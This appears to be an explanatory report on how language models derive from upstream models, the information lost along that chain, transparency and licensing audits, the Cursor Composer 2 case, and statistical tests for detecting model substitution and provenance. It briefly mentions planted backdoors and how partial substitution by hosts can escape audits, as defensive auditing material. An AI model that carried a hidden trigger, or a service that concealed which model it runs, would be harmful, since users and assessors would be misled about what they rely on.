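# Missing Information About Upstream Language Models and Its Effect on Safety Assessment

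## How language models are built from other models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Training a capable model from scratch takes so much text, computing power and money that most organisations start from a model somebody else has trained. They adapt it or build a product around it, and others may then build on the result. Several parties who have never been in contact may therefore have altered the model inside a product before it reaches users. The people who assess the product's safety often know little about what those parties did, which limits what their assessment can establish.

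### Upstream and downstream

An upstream model is one that another model or product builds on. A downstream developer is anyone who modifies an upstream model or builds a product on it. A developer who changes, combines or compresses the weights of existing models creates a derived model. The upstream model whose weights it started from is its base model. A firm that only builds a chat interface for someone else's model is also a downstream developer, but it has not created a derived model.

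*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "upstream provider" for an organisation that develops a general-purpose model and "downstream provider" for one that markets a product containing such a model. An organisation can be both. The American company Thinking Machines Lab, for example, is a downstream provider through its product Tinker. According to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for sharing models, all the models in Tinker are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. In 2026 Thinking Machines also released its own model, Inkling, which has 952 billion weights, and so became upstream of anyone who adapts Inkling.

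Such overlaps seem to be normal. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people who provide, deploy or buy language models. The typical chain they drew from the interviews runs from a dataset to a general model, a fine-tuned model, a software application and finally an end user. Each actor uses what the previous one made and provides something to the next. The chain can also loop, because a company that buys the application may give its own data to the firm that fine-tuned the model.

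Some language models have many descendants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 models on Hugging Face back to a single IBM model, Granite 3.1. Eighteen were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by further training and thirteen by compression. Only two of those eighteen were used to build other models, but their descendants extended the family to five generations. A few other families have nearly forty generations.

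These links matter for safety because one component can pass its properties to another. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain as a network of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and the dependencies between them. Some dependencies link one model to another, and others link a model to an application. An application may inherit vulnerabilities as well as abilities from the model it uses.

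### How many models derive from others

Nobody knows exactly how many language models are built from other models. At the start of December 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models, including image and speech models. More than 170,000 of them were derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

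The Qwen figure depends heavily on the counting rule. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 when including every model with a Qwen tag. In the summer, Hugging Face counted 151,448 while Alibaba reported more than 300,000, a gap that The Next Web pointed out in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Counts also miss some derivatives. Laufer and colleagues could follow only the links recorded on Hugging Face, so a derived model whose maker declared no parent would have looked like an original.

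The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that 85.6% of the models on the platform have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. But reuse is just as common among the largest models. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models.

### The operations that link models

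Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specific set of examples. The developer loads the base model's weights, supplies examples such as medical questions with good answers, and runs the training procedure until the model's output is closer to them. If the weights are W₀ before fine-tuning and W₁ after, then W₁ = W₀ + Δ, where Δ is usually small. Another method, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves W₀ unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which holds a compact version of Δ. An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained for, so anyone who receives one has to know which model that is. Anyone who receives W₁ gets a complete model of the same size and shape as W₀. If they also have a copy of W₀, they can subtract it from W₁ to recover Δ, but Δ is only a set of numbers and does not include the examples that produced it.

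Reinforcement learning also continues a model's training. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and solve problems in mathematics or programming. The next party receives only the new weights and cannot read the scoring rule from them, although that rule defines what the developer counted as good behaviour.

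Merging combines the weights of several models without any training. The simplest method uses two models with identical structure, usually fine-tuned from the same base, and takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights: W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂, with a between 0 and 1. This needs no training data and little computing power. The result looks like any other set of weights, and nobody can recover the two parents from W alone because infinitely many pairs have the same average. Merged models made up only 1.3% of 2025 downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

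Quantized models made up 12.2%, three times their share of the year before. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Weights commonly take up 16 bits each, whereas a 4-bit version allows only sixteen values per weight, which a scaling factor adjusts to fit each small block of weights. A model with 8 billion weights then shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, and an ordinary laptop can run it. Rounding to the nearest available value slightly changes nearly every weight, and later users cannot recover the original numbers from the rounded ones. Some methods use sample texts to decide how to round, so even quantization can involve data that later users never see. Intermediaries who train no models from scratch do much of this work. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

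Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It does not change the teacher's weights or copy them into the student, which can have a different size and structure. The student often starts from a third party's base model, in which case its weights descend from that base and only its training examples come from the teacher. A model's ancestry, the chain of models whose weights it descends from, therefore does not include teachers, and a full account of the model has to name them separately. Someone who downloads the student can see its weights, but learns whether it had a teacher, and which model that was, only if the developer discloses it.

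The last link is hosting, which does not itself change the weights. A company keeps a model on its own computers, and customers' software sends it text and receives text back through a programming interface. The company may be the model's developer or a third party. Some hosts also fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, without giving the customer the resulting weights. Customers see a model name, a price and the outputs, but not whether the host has quantized the model, added its own instructions or filters, or replaced the model with a new version.

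### Having the weights and knowing the history

An assessor who can use a model only through an interface is limited to black-box testing, which means trying inputs and studying outputs. With open weights, the assessor can also examine the model's internal workings, which is called white-box testing. The assessor can also keep a fixed copy, so that the model doesn't change during testing, and run as many trials as the budget allows without anyone's permission.

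A model's provenance is its full history, including the models it was built from, its training data, every modification, who made each modification, and who handled the files. The weights result from this history but contain no readable record of it. A downloaded model usually comes with a small configuration file that gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers, but any information about its past depends on what its makers chose to write down.

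A model with published weights is "open weight" but not necessarily "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI model to come with its weights and detailed information about its training data. Few well-known models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analyzed sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the required information about training data.

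### A clinic's assistant

The following invented example combines several of these operations in sequence. A clinic buys an assistant that answers staff questions about medicines and drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinic does not want patient data to leave the building, so the model has to run on a computer there.

The model began as an open-weight model from a large laboratory. One developer fine-tuned it on medical questions and answers. Another developer independently fine-tuned the original model on everyday conversation to make it friendlier. A hobbyist liked both versions and averaged their weights. A repackager then quantized the merged model to 4 bits so it would fit on a modest machine. A software vendor downloaded the quantized file, added written instructions and a search function over the clinic's own guidelines, and sold the product to the clinic.

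The vendor's model depends on the work of five parties, and the vendor has no contract with any of them. It has the weights and can test them as much as it likes. But it did not choose the medical examples, does not know what the conversational examples contained, and had no say in how much each parent model contributed to the average. When the clinic asks whether the assistant is safe, the vendor or an assessor it hires has to account for all of this.

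### What a comprehensive safety assessment covers

A good assessor would begin with the model's capabilities, including ones the clinic never wanted, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a poison. They would look for harmful behaviour, such as stating invented facts confidently, giving some groups of patients worse advice than others, or helping with requests that the assistant ought to refuse. For security, they would check whether a cleverly worded message from outside could extract another patient's record, and whether anyone along the chain had planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They would assess reliability in the intended use separately, because a model that does well on medical examination questions may still mishandle this clinic's abbreviations or a question that a nurse types in a hurry and leaves unfinished.

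The assessor also needs to estimate how likely each identified harm is and how severe it would be. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two. They distinguish risk from a risk source, which is anything that, alone or together with something else, can give rise to risk, and from a risk management measure, which is anything designed to reduce risk.

Suppose that rounding the weights has made the assistant slightly worse with numbers, and it now gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 10,000. The damaged arithmetic is a risk source. If the clinic's staff ask it 50,000 questions about doses in a year, they will get about five wrong answers. A rule that a pharmacist must check each dose is a risk management measure. If the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, about one wrong dose will get through every two years. How severe that is depends on the drug. A measure that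 works badly can itself become a risk source, for instance if the pharmacist comes to trust the assistant and stops checking carefully. This calculation needs the error rate of the quantized merge in the clinic's office, which may differ from that of the laboratory's original model because of the modifications made since.

Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a cycle in which engineers identify risk sources, estimate the risks, choose measures, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process, even after release. Deciding what is acceptable is, in their view, arguably the hardest step, because it calls for moral as well as technical judgment. The main difficulty in identifying risk sources is making sure that none is missed. They offer their catalogue as a checklist but warn that it is not exhaustive. Its entries range from the effects of AI on society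 to how a developer collected data, trained the model and fine-tuned it. For the clinic's assistant, the entries about data and training concern work that other people did before the vendor downloaded the file, and inspecting the file will resolve few of them.

A comprehensive assessment examines each kind of harm that could plausibly matter, using evidence about the actual product in its actual use. It also reports its residual uncertainty, which is what the assessor still does not know about the model's risks when the work ends. Even a comprehensive assessment leaves some uncertainty, and Gipiškis and colleagues accept that no step of the process reaches absolute certainty, since people make mistakes at every step.

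## What developers are not told about the models they use

The vendor that sells the clinic its assistant has a file of weights and, at best, a few pages of description from the model's earlier developers. Those pages usually leave out much of what an assessor needs. The missing information falls under eight subjects.

| Missing information | Question it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|
| Training data and its sources | Did the model learn from dangerous, private, biased or tampered material, and did it see the test questions in advance? |
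| Ancestry | Which flaws of earlier models could this one have inherited? |
| Modifications | Which of the earlier test results still apply? |
| Safety training | Which requests did a developer teach the model to refuse, and in which languages? |
| Evaluation methods and failed tests | Does a good result reflect the model or the choice of test? |
| Known flaws | Which failures have others already seen, and under what conditions? |
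| Security of the weights | Could someone have stolen the weights, or altered them before they reached the vendor? |
| Later changes to a served model | Do customers still use the version that the assessor tested? |

Training data affects several of the other questions. If the developer who fine-tuned the clinic's model on medical questions took some of them from a licensing exam, and the vendor later tests the model on that exam, a high score may mean only that the model has memorised the answers. The vendor cannot correct for this without knowing which questions the fine-tuning set contained.

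If a developer runs twenty safety tests and publishes only the fifteen that the model passed, every published result may be true, but readers who rely on the report will overestimate the model's safety. Developers also need to publish their test methods, because a refusal rate of 99% means little unless the reader knows which requests the testers tried and whether they reworded them after a refusal.

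Knowing a model's ancestry is especially valuable because a vendor can then look up what the base model's developer published about its data and tests. Some companies do not name the base model of their products at all, which leaves vendors unable to look up this information.

### What people along the chain want to know

Balayn and colleagues' interviews at 12 organisations suggest which questions matter in practice. Customers mostly asked about the finished product. Two thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust over issues such as poor performance and bias, and those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals wondered about privacy and wrong answers. A consultant at a company that provides language models described customers who wanted proof before they adopted the system. One of their worries was that it might serve employees badly if they asked about benefits in an unusual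 way.

People who build or oversee these systems looked beyond the product to its components and training data. Engineers and researchers talked about training data diverse enough to make a model less biased. AI governance staff cared whether the developer had treated data labellers properly and kept out copyrighted material. Six participants at customer organisations wanted to trust the components as well as the product, partly because they saw the components' quality as a sign of the product's quality.

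The researchers inferred these needs from conversations about daily work rather than asking participants what information they lacked. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two language model providers, so the interviews represent sellers better than buyers. Even so, they suggest that missing information often does not stop a purchase. Some organisations relied on a component they did not trust because they had no alternative. An engineer at one provider said that customers' trust in its older AI products carried over to its new ones, which requires no information about the new model.

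### Five reasons why information is missing

A model's maker may withhold information it has. A company that licenses training text from publishers knows whom it paid, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only IBM, of the 13 large developers examined, named its licensed data sources, despite widespread press reports of such deals. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data.

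In other cases nobody recorded the information. The popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, lists 21 training datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of them have no declared licence. A developer who wants to know what rights come with those nine would have to ask whoever collected the data, who may be unreachable or may never have known.

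Information can also exist upstream but be lost when someone passes the model on. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a type of licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Jewitt and colleagues identified 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, and 314 of them had dropped the StarCoder terms. A clinic that bought one of those 314 applications would find no record of the restrictions in it.

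False information about a dataset can be worse than missing information, because developers who notice a gap know to ask about it. The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, though the rights holders had never agreed to this. Developers who trusted the licence had no reason to look further, whether or not the person who applied it meant to deceive anyone.

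Finally, a model's maker may not have the missing information. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, publish its weights, data and training code. But to teach Apertus how to behave, they used answers written by other models and relied partly on a model to score them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer who does this may pass on the other models' biases without being aware of them. Even a completely honest developer could not disclose biases it did not know about.

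None of the 13 companies in the index discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Some may have measured the overlap and withheld the result, while others may never have measured it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. A duty to disclose could therefore make companies release the results they have, but it would not supply results for models whose overlap was never measured.

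### How much the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build on. Researchers at several American universities have used it since 2023. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In the third edition, published in December 2025, they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussing the rest. Companies can then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by describing poor practices in detail.

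Thirty-four of the indicators concern what went into the model. Twelve cover how the company acquired its data, for example by crawling the web, keeping users' conversations, buying licences, paying people to write examples or generating text with another model. Three cover how it filtered and processed the data. Five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can see or recreate it. Nine are about computing power and its environmental impact, three about training methods and code, and two about the model's price and how the staff who built it were organised.

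The 13 companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 on these upstream indicators, with a median of 6. IBM earned all 34 points, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. Eight companies earned no points for disclosures about the properties of their data.

Other indicators address ancestry, testing, security and updates. Wan and colleagues report how many companies met each one:

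| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Models that the model derives from or depends on | 7 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence of how well the safety measures work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |
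| Protection of the weights against theft | 8 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |

Companies published results far more often than the means to check them, and they said more about their models' capabilities than about the risks. The change logs are less useful than they seem because at least six companies published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a customer to stay on the version that an assessor examined.

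A company can earn a point without giving the public the full answer. For each type of data, the index requires only the five largest sources. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that holds it. Even IBM's perfect upstream score may therefore leave gaps in what the public knows.

Business customers seem to get more information than consumers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points overall. Seven that serve both markets averaged about 30, and the two consumer companies scored about eight points lower than that. On the upstream indicators, the business group earned roughly five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks for assurances. This explanation fits the interviews,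 but the business group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, but publishing the weights did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek scored 32, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models have many derivatives, scored 26.

The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so this 30% drop does not measure the change in what companies disclosed. Fifty-five indicators were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For instance, a developer could once earn a point for a vague statement that its model generates text, but to earn it now, the developer has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

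The group of companies also changed. Nine appeared in both years, and the four added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition explains roughly half of the fall.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also gathered information differently from the 2024 edition. The 2024 edition scored only companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves, while the 2025 edition compiled the reports for six companies from public sources. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the 2025 index's summary page. This drop is a sign of declining openness, as are some individual cases. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

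### What publishers record on Hugging Face

The clinic's model passed through a hobbyist and a repackager, and the index does not cover people like them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) looked at a much wider range of publishers in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They began with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran a tool that collects the published information into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and licences that went into a system. The tool then scores each AIBOM's completeness from 0 to 100.

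The AIBOMs scored 54.3 on average, and the highest score was 68.7. These scores overstate how much the AIBOMs reveal about the models, because twenty points are for required fields, such as a serial number and the name of the file format, which every AIBOM had. The models averaged only about six of the thirty points for the contents of the model card, the document in which a publisher describes how a model was made and its uses, test results and limits.

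About 39% of the models had a declared dataset, 17% had stated technical limitations, and 10% had anything the tool recognised as an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had text in the description field, but it was a placeholder in all but 211 cases.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use and no information about training for any of the 97,940 models. It is unlikely that no publisher wrote about either, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The true share of models with documented limitations and safety risks could therefore be higher. However, the tool counts a field as present even if its text is vague or out of date.

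The gaps also tend to occur together. Documentation listed technical limitations for 49% of models with a declared dataset and a linked research paper, compared with 7% of models with neither. An assessor who cannot find out what data a model was trained on will probably not find a list of its limitations either.

*Don't Trust the Label* cites a much lower figure for datasets, that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The figure comes from an earlier audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). They retrieved the records of all 1,922,385 models on the platform on 8 August 2025 and found that 136,890 named a training dataset in their metadata, the structured fields that software can read. More records, 29.6%, named a base model.

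The 7% and 39% figures differ largely because the researchers counted different models. The lower figure includes every upload, however obscure. When Jewitt and colleagues narrowed their sample to models with at least one "like" from a user, plus the ancestors of those models, they could link 26% to a dataset, counting datasets that only an ancestor had declared. Datasets that a publisher mentions only in prose may not appear in the metadata. So 7.1% is a fair figure for the platform as a whole but too low for the models people use, about 60% of which still declare nothing.

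A declaration may not be much help, either. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names and could not match 2,321 of them to a dataset on the platform. These counts also don't show whether a publisher listed every dataset or only some.

The components of finished applications are even harder to trace. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to trace them for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Just over half (2,008) listed the models they used, and only 308 directly mentioned their datasets. Software libraries were much easier to trace, because programmers list them in a file that a computer reads when it installs the program. Training data has no equivalent file, and a model runs equally well without a record of what went into it, so no error prompts anyone to add one.

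### Licence labels with nothing behind them

Licences can be used to measure what happens to information as it passes from datasets to models to applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues linked datasets to the models that declare them, and those models to applications on GitHub, producing 232,270 chains of one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no known licence. In 91,067 chains (39%), a definite licence label appeared downstream of something whose licence was unknown, so someone who checked only the last label would have missed the gap.

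Safety information has to reach developers by the same route as licence information. A licence label is about the shortest and most standardised piece of information a publisher can pass on. If developers often lose or replace a label of one or two words, they seem unlikely to pass on a page about known flaws more reliably.

Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category of licence with stronger obligations lasted in fewer than 7%. Jewitt and colleagues think developers who cannot meet an upstream condition probably either apply a permissive label to their own work or leave the label off. The 95.1% may overstate how carefully developers preserve permissive labels, since many applications would have carried one anyway. An earlier audit by the same researchers supports this suspicion. Permissive licences usually require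 anyone who redistributes the work to keep its copyright notice, but the notice was kept in only 121 of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application.

The 91,067 chains stem from a smaller number of mistakes, because a popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains. Among datasets without a known licence, a tenth accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model derived from such a dataset was given a definite licence label. ImageNet-1K, a set of pictures for training image-recognition models, alone reached 1,709 applications. Clarifying the licences of a few such datasets would therefore remove much of the problem.

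The study may overcount unknowns because it treats vague labels such as "other" as unknown. But it may also understate how much information is missing, because it could include only models that declare their training data. This excludes the great majority of models, which an outsider has no way to check.

### Fully transparent models with opaque components

A few developers publish almost everything about their models. Zingg and colleagues call a model fully transparent if its developer publishes the weights, all or most of the training data, and the code and documentation behind the training. Their examples include OLMo from the American research institute Ai2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Apertus. An assessor can search the training data of such a model for test questions and so investigate the overlap between the two, which none of the 13 companies in the index discloses.

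Many of these models nevertheless learned from models that are not transparent. After Nemotron's initial training, NVIDIA taught it mathematics and programming using data that consists largely of answers written by other language models. An assessor can read those answers, but if the model that wrote them is closed, the assessor cannot examine its weights or find out what it learned from. Zingg and colleagues point to evidence that a model can acquire traits from another model by training on its outputs. They also note that a developer can make sure it has the rights to its own training data without being able to do the same for the model that generated some of it.

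Zingg and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The gap is surely smaller than with a wholly secret training set, because the generated text can be inspected. But reading the text may not reveal an inherited bias. If a teacher model slightly favours one kind of answer, each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the preference would show only when thousands are compared.

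Full transparency has other limits. The definition allows some omissions, and NVIDIA withholds data it has no right to redistribute. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the content at those addresses can change or disappear. The datasets are also too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly, even with automated tools.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights. They can often check ordinary open-source software by rebuilding the program from its code and seeing whether the two copies match exactly. But training a language model twice on the same data with the same code gives different weights, because training is partly random, and few organisations could afford the second run anyway. Users of even a fully transparent model therefore have to trust that its developer described the training truthfully.

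A fully transparent developer should be able to name the models that wrote or scored its training examples, since proper documentation of generated data includes how the developer produced it. But the developer may know no more than the assessor about what went into those models.

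## Undisclosed base models and the tests that identify them

On 19 March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched Composer 2, a programming model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post described the model as "frontier-level" for coding and gave its prices and test scores. Cursor attributed the improved scores to its first run of continued pretraining, or training an existing model further on a large amount of text. It did not name the model it had started from.

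A developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model of Cursor's Composer 2 within hours of its release. According to VentureBeat, Fynn passed the editor's internet traffic through a program that displays it and saw a request for a model called "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so the discovery probably depended on a brief oversight. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

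Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the link to Kimi K2.5 within hours. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot added that Cursor had access to the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming the base model was "a miss" and promised to name it for the next model.

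Robinson also stated that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing for further training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower quantity. Neither figure measures how much of Kimi K2.5's behaviour remains in Composer 2. Nearly all the weights started from Moonshot's values, and further training on code may barely affect how a model responds to requests unrelated to code.

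Later in March, Cursor published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor compared possible base models on their knowledge of programming, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently they would run. The report lists no safety test among these criteria.

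Before the discovery, customers could test Composer 2 through the editor, but they could not know that Kimi K2.5's documentation, licence and outside safety evaluations were relevant. They had no reason to download Kimi K2.5 and give both models the same dangerous requests to see which refusals Cursor's training had strengthened or weakened. Nor would they have known to check Composer 2 for any flaw reported in Kimi K2.5. A customer with a policy on models from particular countries could not have applied it to Composer 2.

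Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* in the newsletter The Batch. In both cases the descent is certain because the developer has confirmed it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of less certain cases, in which developers may have fine-tuned supposedly independent models from someone else's base. The evidence in those reports suggests descent, but Qiu and colleagues treat it only as a possibility.

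### Descent, imitation and substitution

Three questions about a model's origin are easy to confuse: whether its weights were derived from another model's, whether it was trained on another model's outputs, and whether a provider is serving the model it names.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from its own much larger model, R1. A hosting company that offers the model under its full name might serve exactly what DeepSeek published, but it might also serve a quantized copy or send some requests to a cheaper model.

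The best way to establish that two models share weights is to compare the weights, if both models are available. To find out whether one model was trained on another's outputs, an assessor has to look for similar behaviour, which can also have other causes. To check which model a provider is serving, an assessor needs a trusted copy of the named model, or at least trusted access to one.

### Checking which model a provider serves

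*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether a provider's model matches a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both several times. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies will usually give different answers, and the tester has to compare the general pattern across the two samples of text.

The tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both contain the same token (a word or fragment of a word). Let a be the average count for pairs from the trusted copy, b the average for pairs from the provider, and c the average for pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is a + b − 2c. If the provider serves the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

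If 50-token answers match at an average of six positions within each group and four positions across groups, the distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

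Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against alterations such as quantization, using an average of ten answers per prompt. It detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three quarters of swaps between close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In summer 2024, they audited 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed by more than a different model's outputs would have.

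A difference between a provider's answers and those of the official model does not prove fraud, because the provider may have quantized the model, added a watermark to its text or made a programming mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to commercial models. The models that one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official models. The paper also warns that passing the test does not prove honesty; a pass covers only the prompts in the test.

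Dishonest providers can also make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some answers. Outputs can vary even when a provider is honest, because providers often choose their own settings without documenting them, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A test that allows for all of this variation may miss real substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes partial model substitution, which affects only some answers, from a change of settings, which affects them all. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates each returned answer's surprise, a measure of how improbable the answer is under that model. Each answer's score is z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation. The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores best balance around zero, which removes most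 of the effect of legitimate settings. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what legitimate settings produce.

On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the new method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the short-answer experiments, model equality testing had no power once the researchers had calibrated it to tolerate the same honest variation. Under ordinary user settings, however, the new method never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous version of the same Qwen model when those answers came from the developer's own platform, and it detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. This kind of replacement matters for safety assessment because two versions of a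 model may have had different safety training.

*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, so it cannot check a service that claims to offer a closed model such as GPT-5. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires only text from the suspect service and from an official one. It repeatedly asks each service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because how often each option is chosen differs between models. Miao and colleagues reported high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using five such questions and 250 requests. They estimated that an audit would cost less than five cents for the four models they priced.

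Their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added instruction or a change to the settings. This matters more in a billing dispute than in a safety assessment, since a hidden instruction can also make earlier safety results inapplicable. Quantization is harder to detect consistently. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), researchers could detect a 4-bit copy of a model with 4 billion weights with every test question, but for smaller models detection depended on the question.

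Other methods check whether a service has changed since an earlier date, which would help an assessor decide when to repeat a test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a service reports for the first token of its answer. Many services do not report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) works without them by finding prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied as the most likely. A slight change in the model can break the tie, and the tester then sees different tokens. This approach costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

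### Provenance testing step by step

All of these checks start from a model that the provider has named. When a developer names no base, as with Composer 2, an assessor has to work from a list of suspects. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this that needs only the models' outputs. It relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually continues to resemble its base more than it resembles unrelated models. The procedure is as follows:

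1. Choose many short, random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be a poor choice, because almost any model would continue it with "be".
2. Give the prompts to the suspect model and the candidate base, and record the share on which both produce the same next token.
3. Do the same with several control models, which resemble the candidate in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect.
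4. For each control, test whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with that control.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if every comparison is significant.

The tests need controls because no fixed level of agreement between two models proves that one is derived from the other. Two unrelated models might agree on 35% of prompts because both have learned ordinary English.

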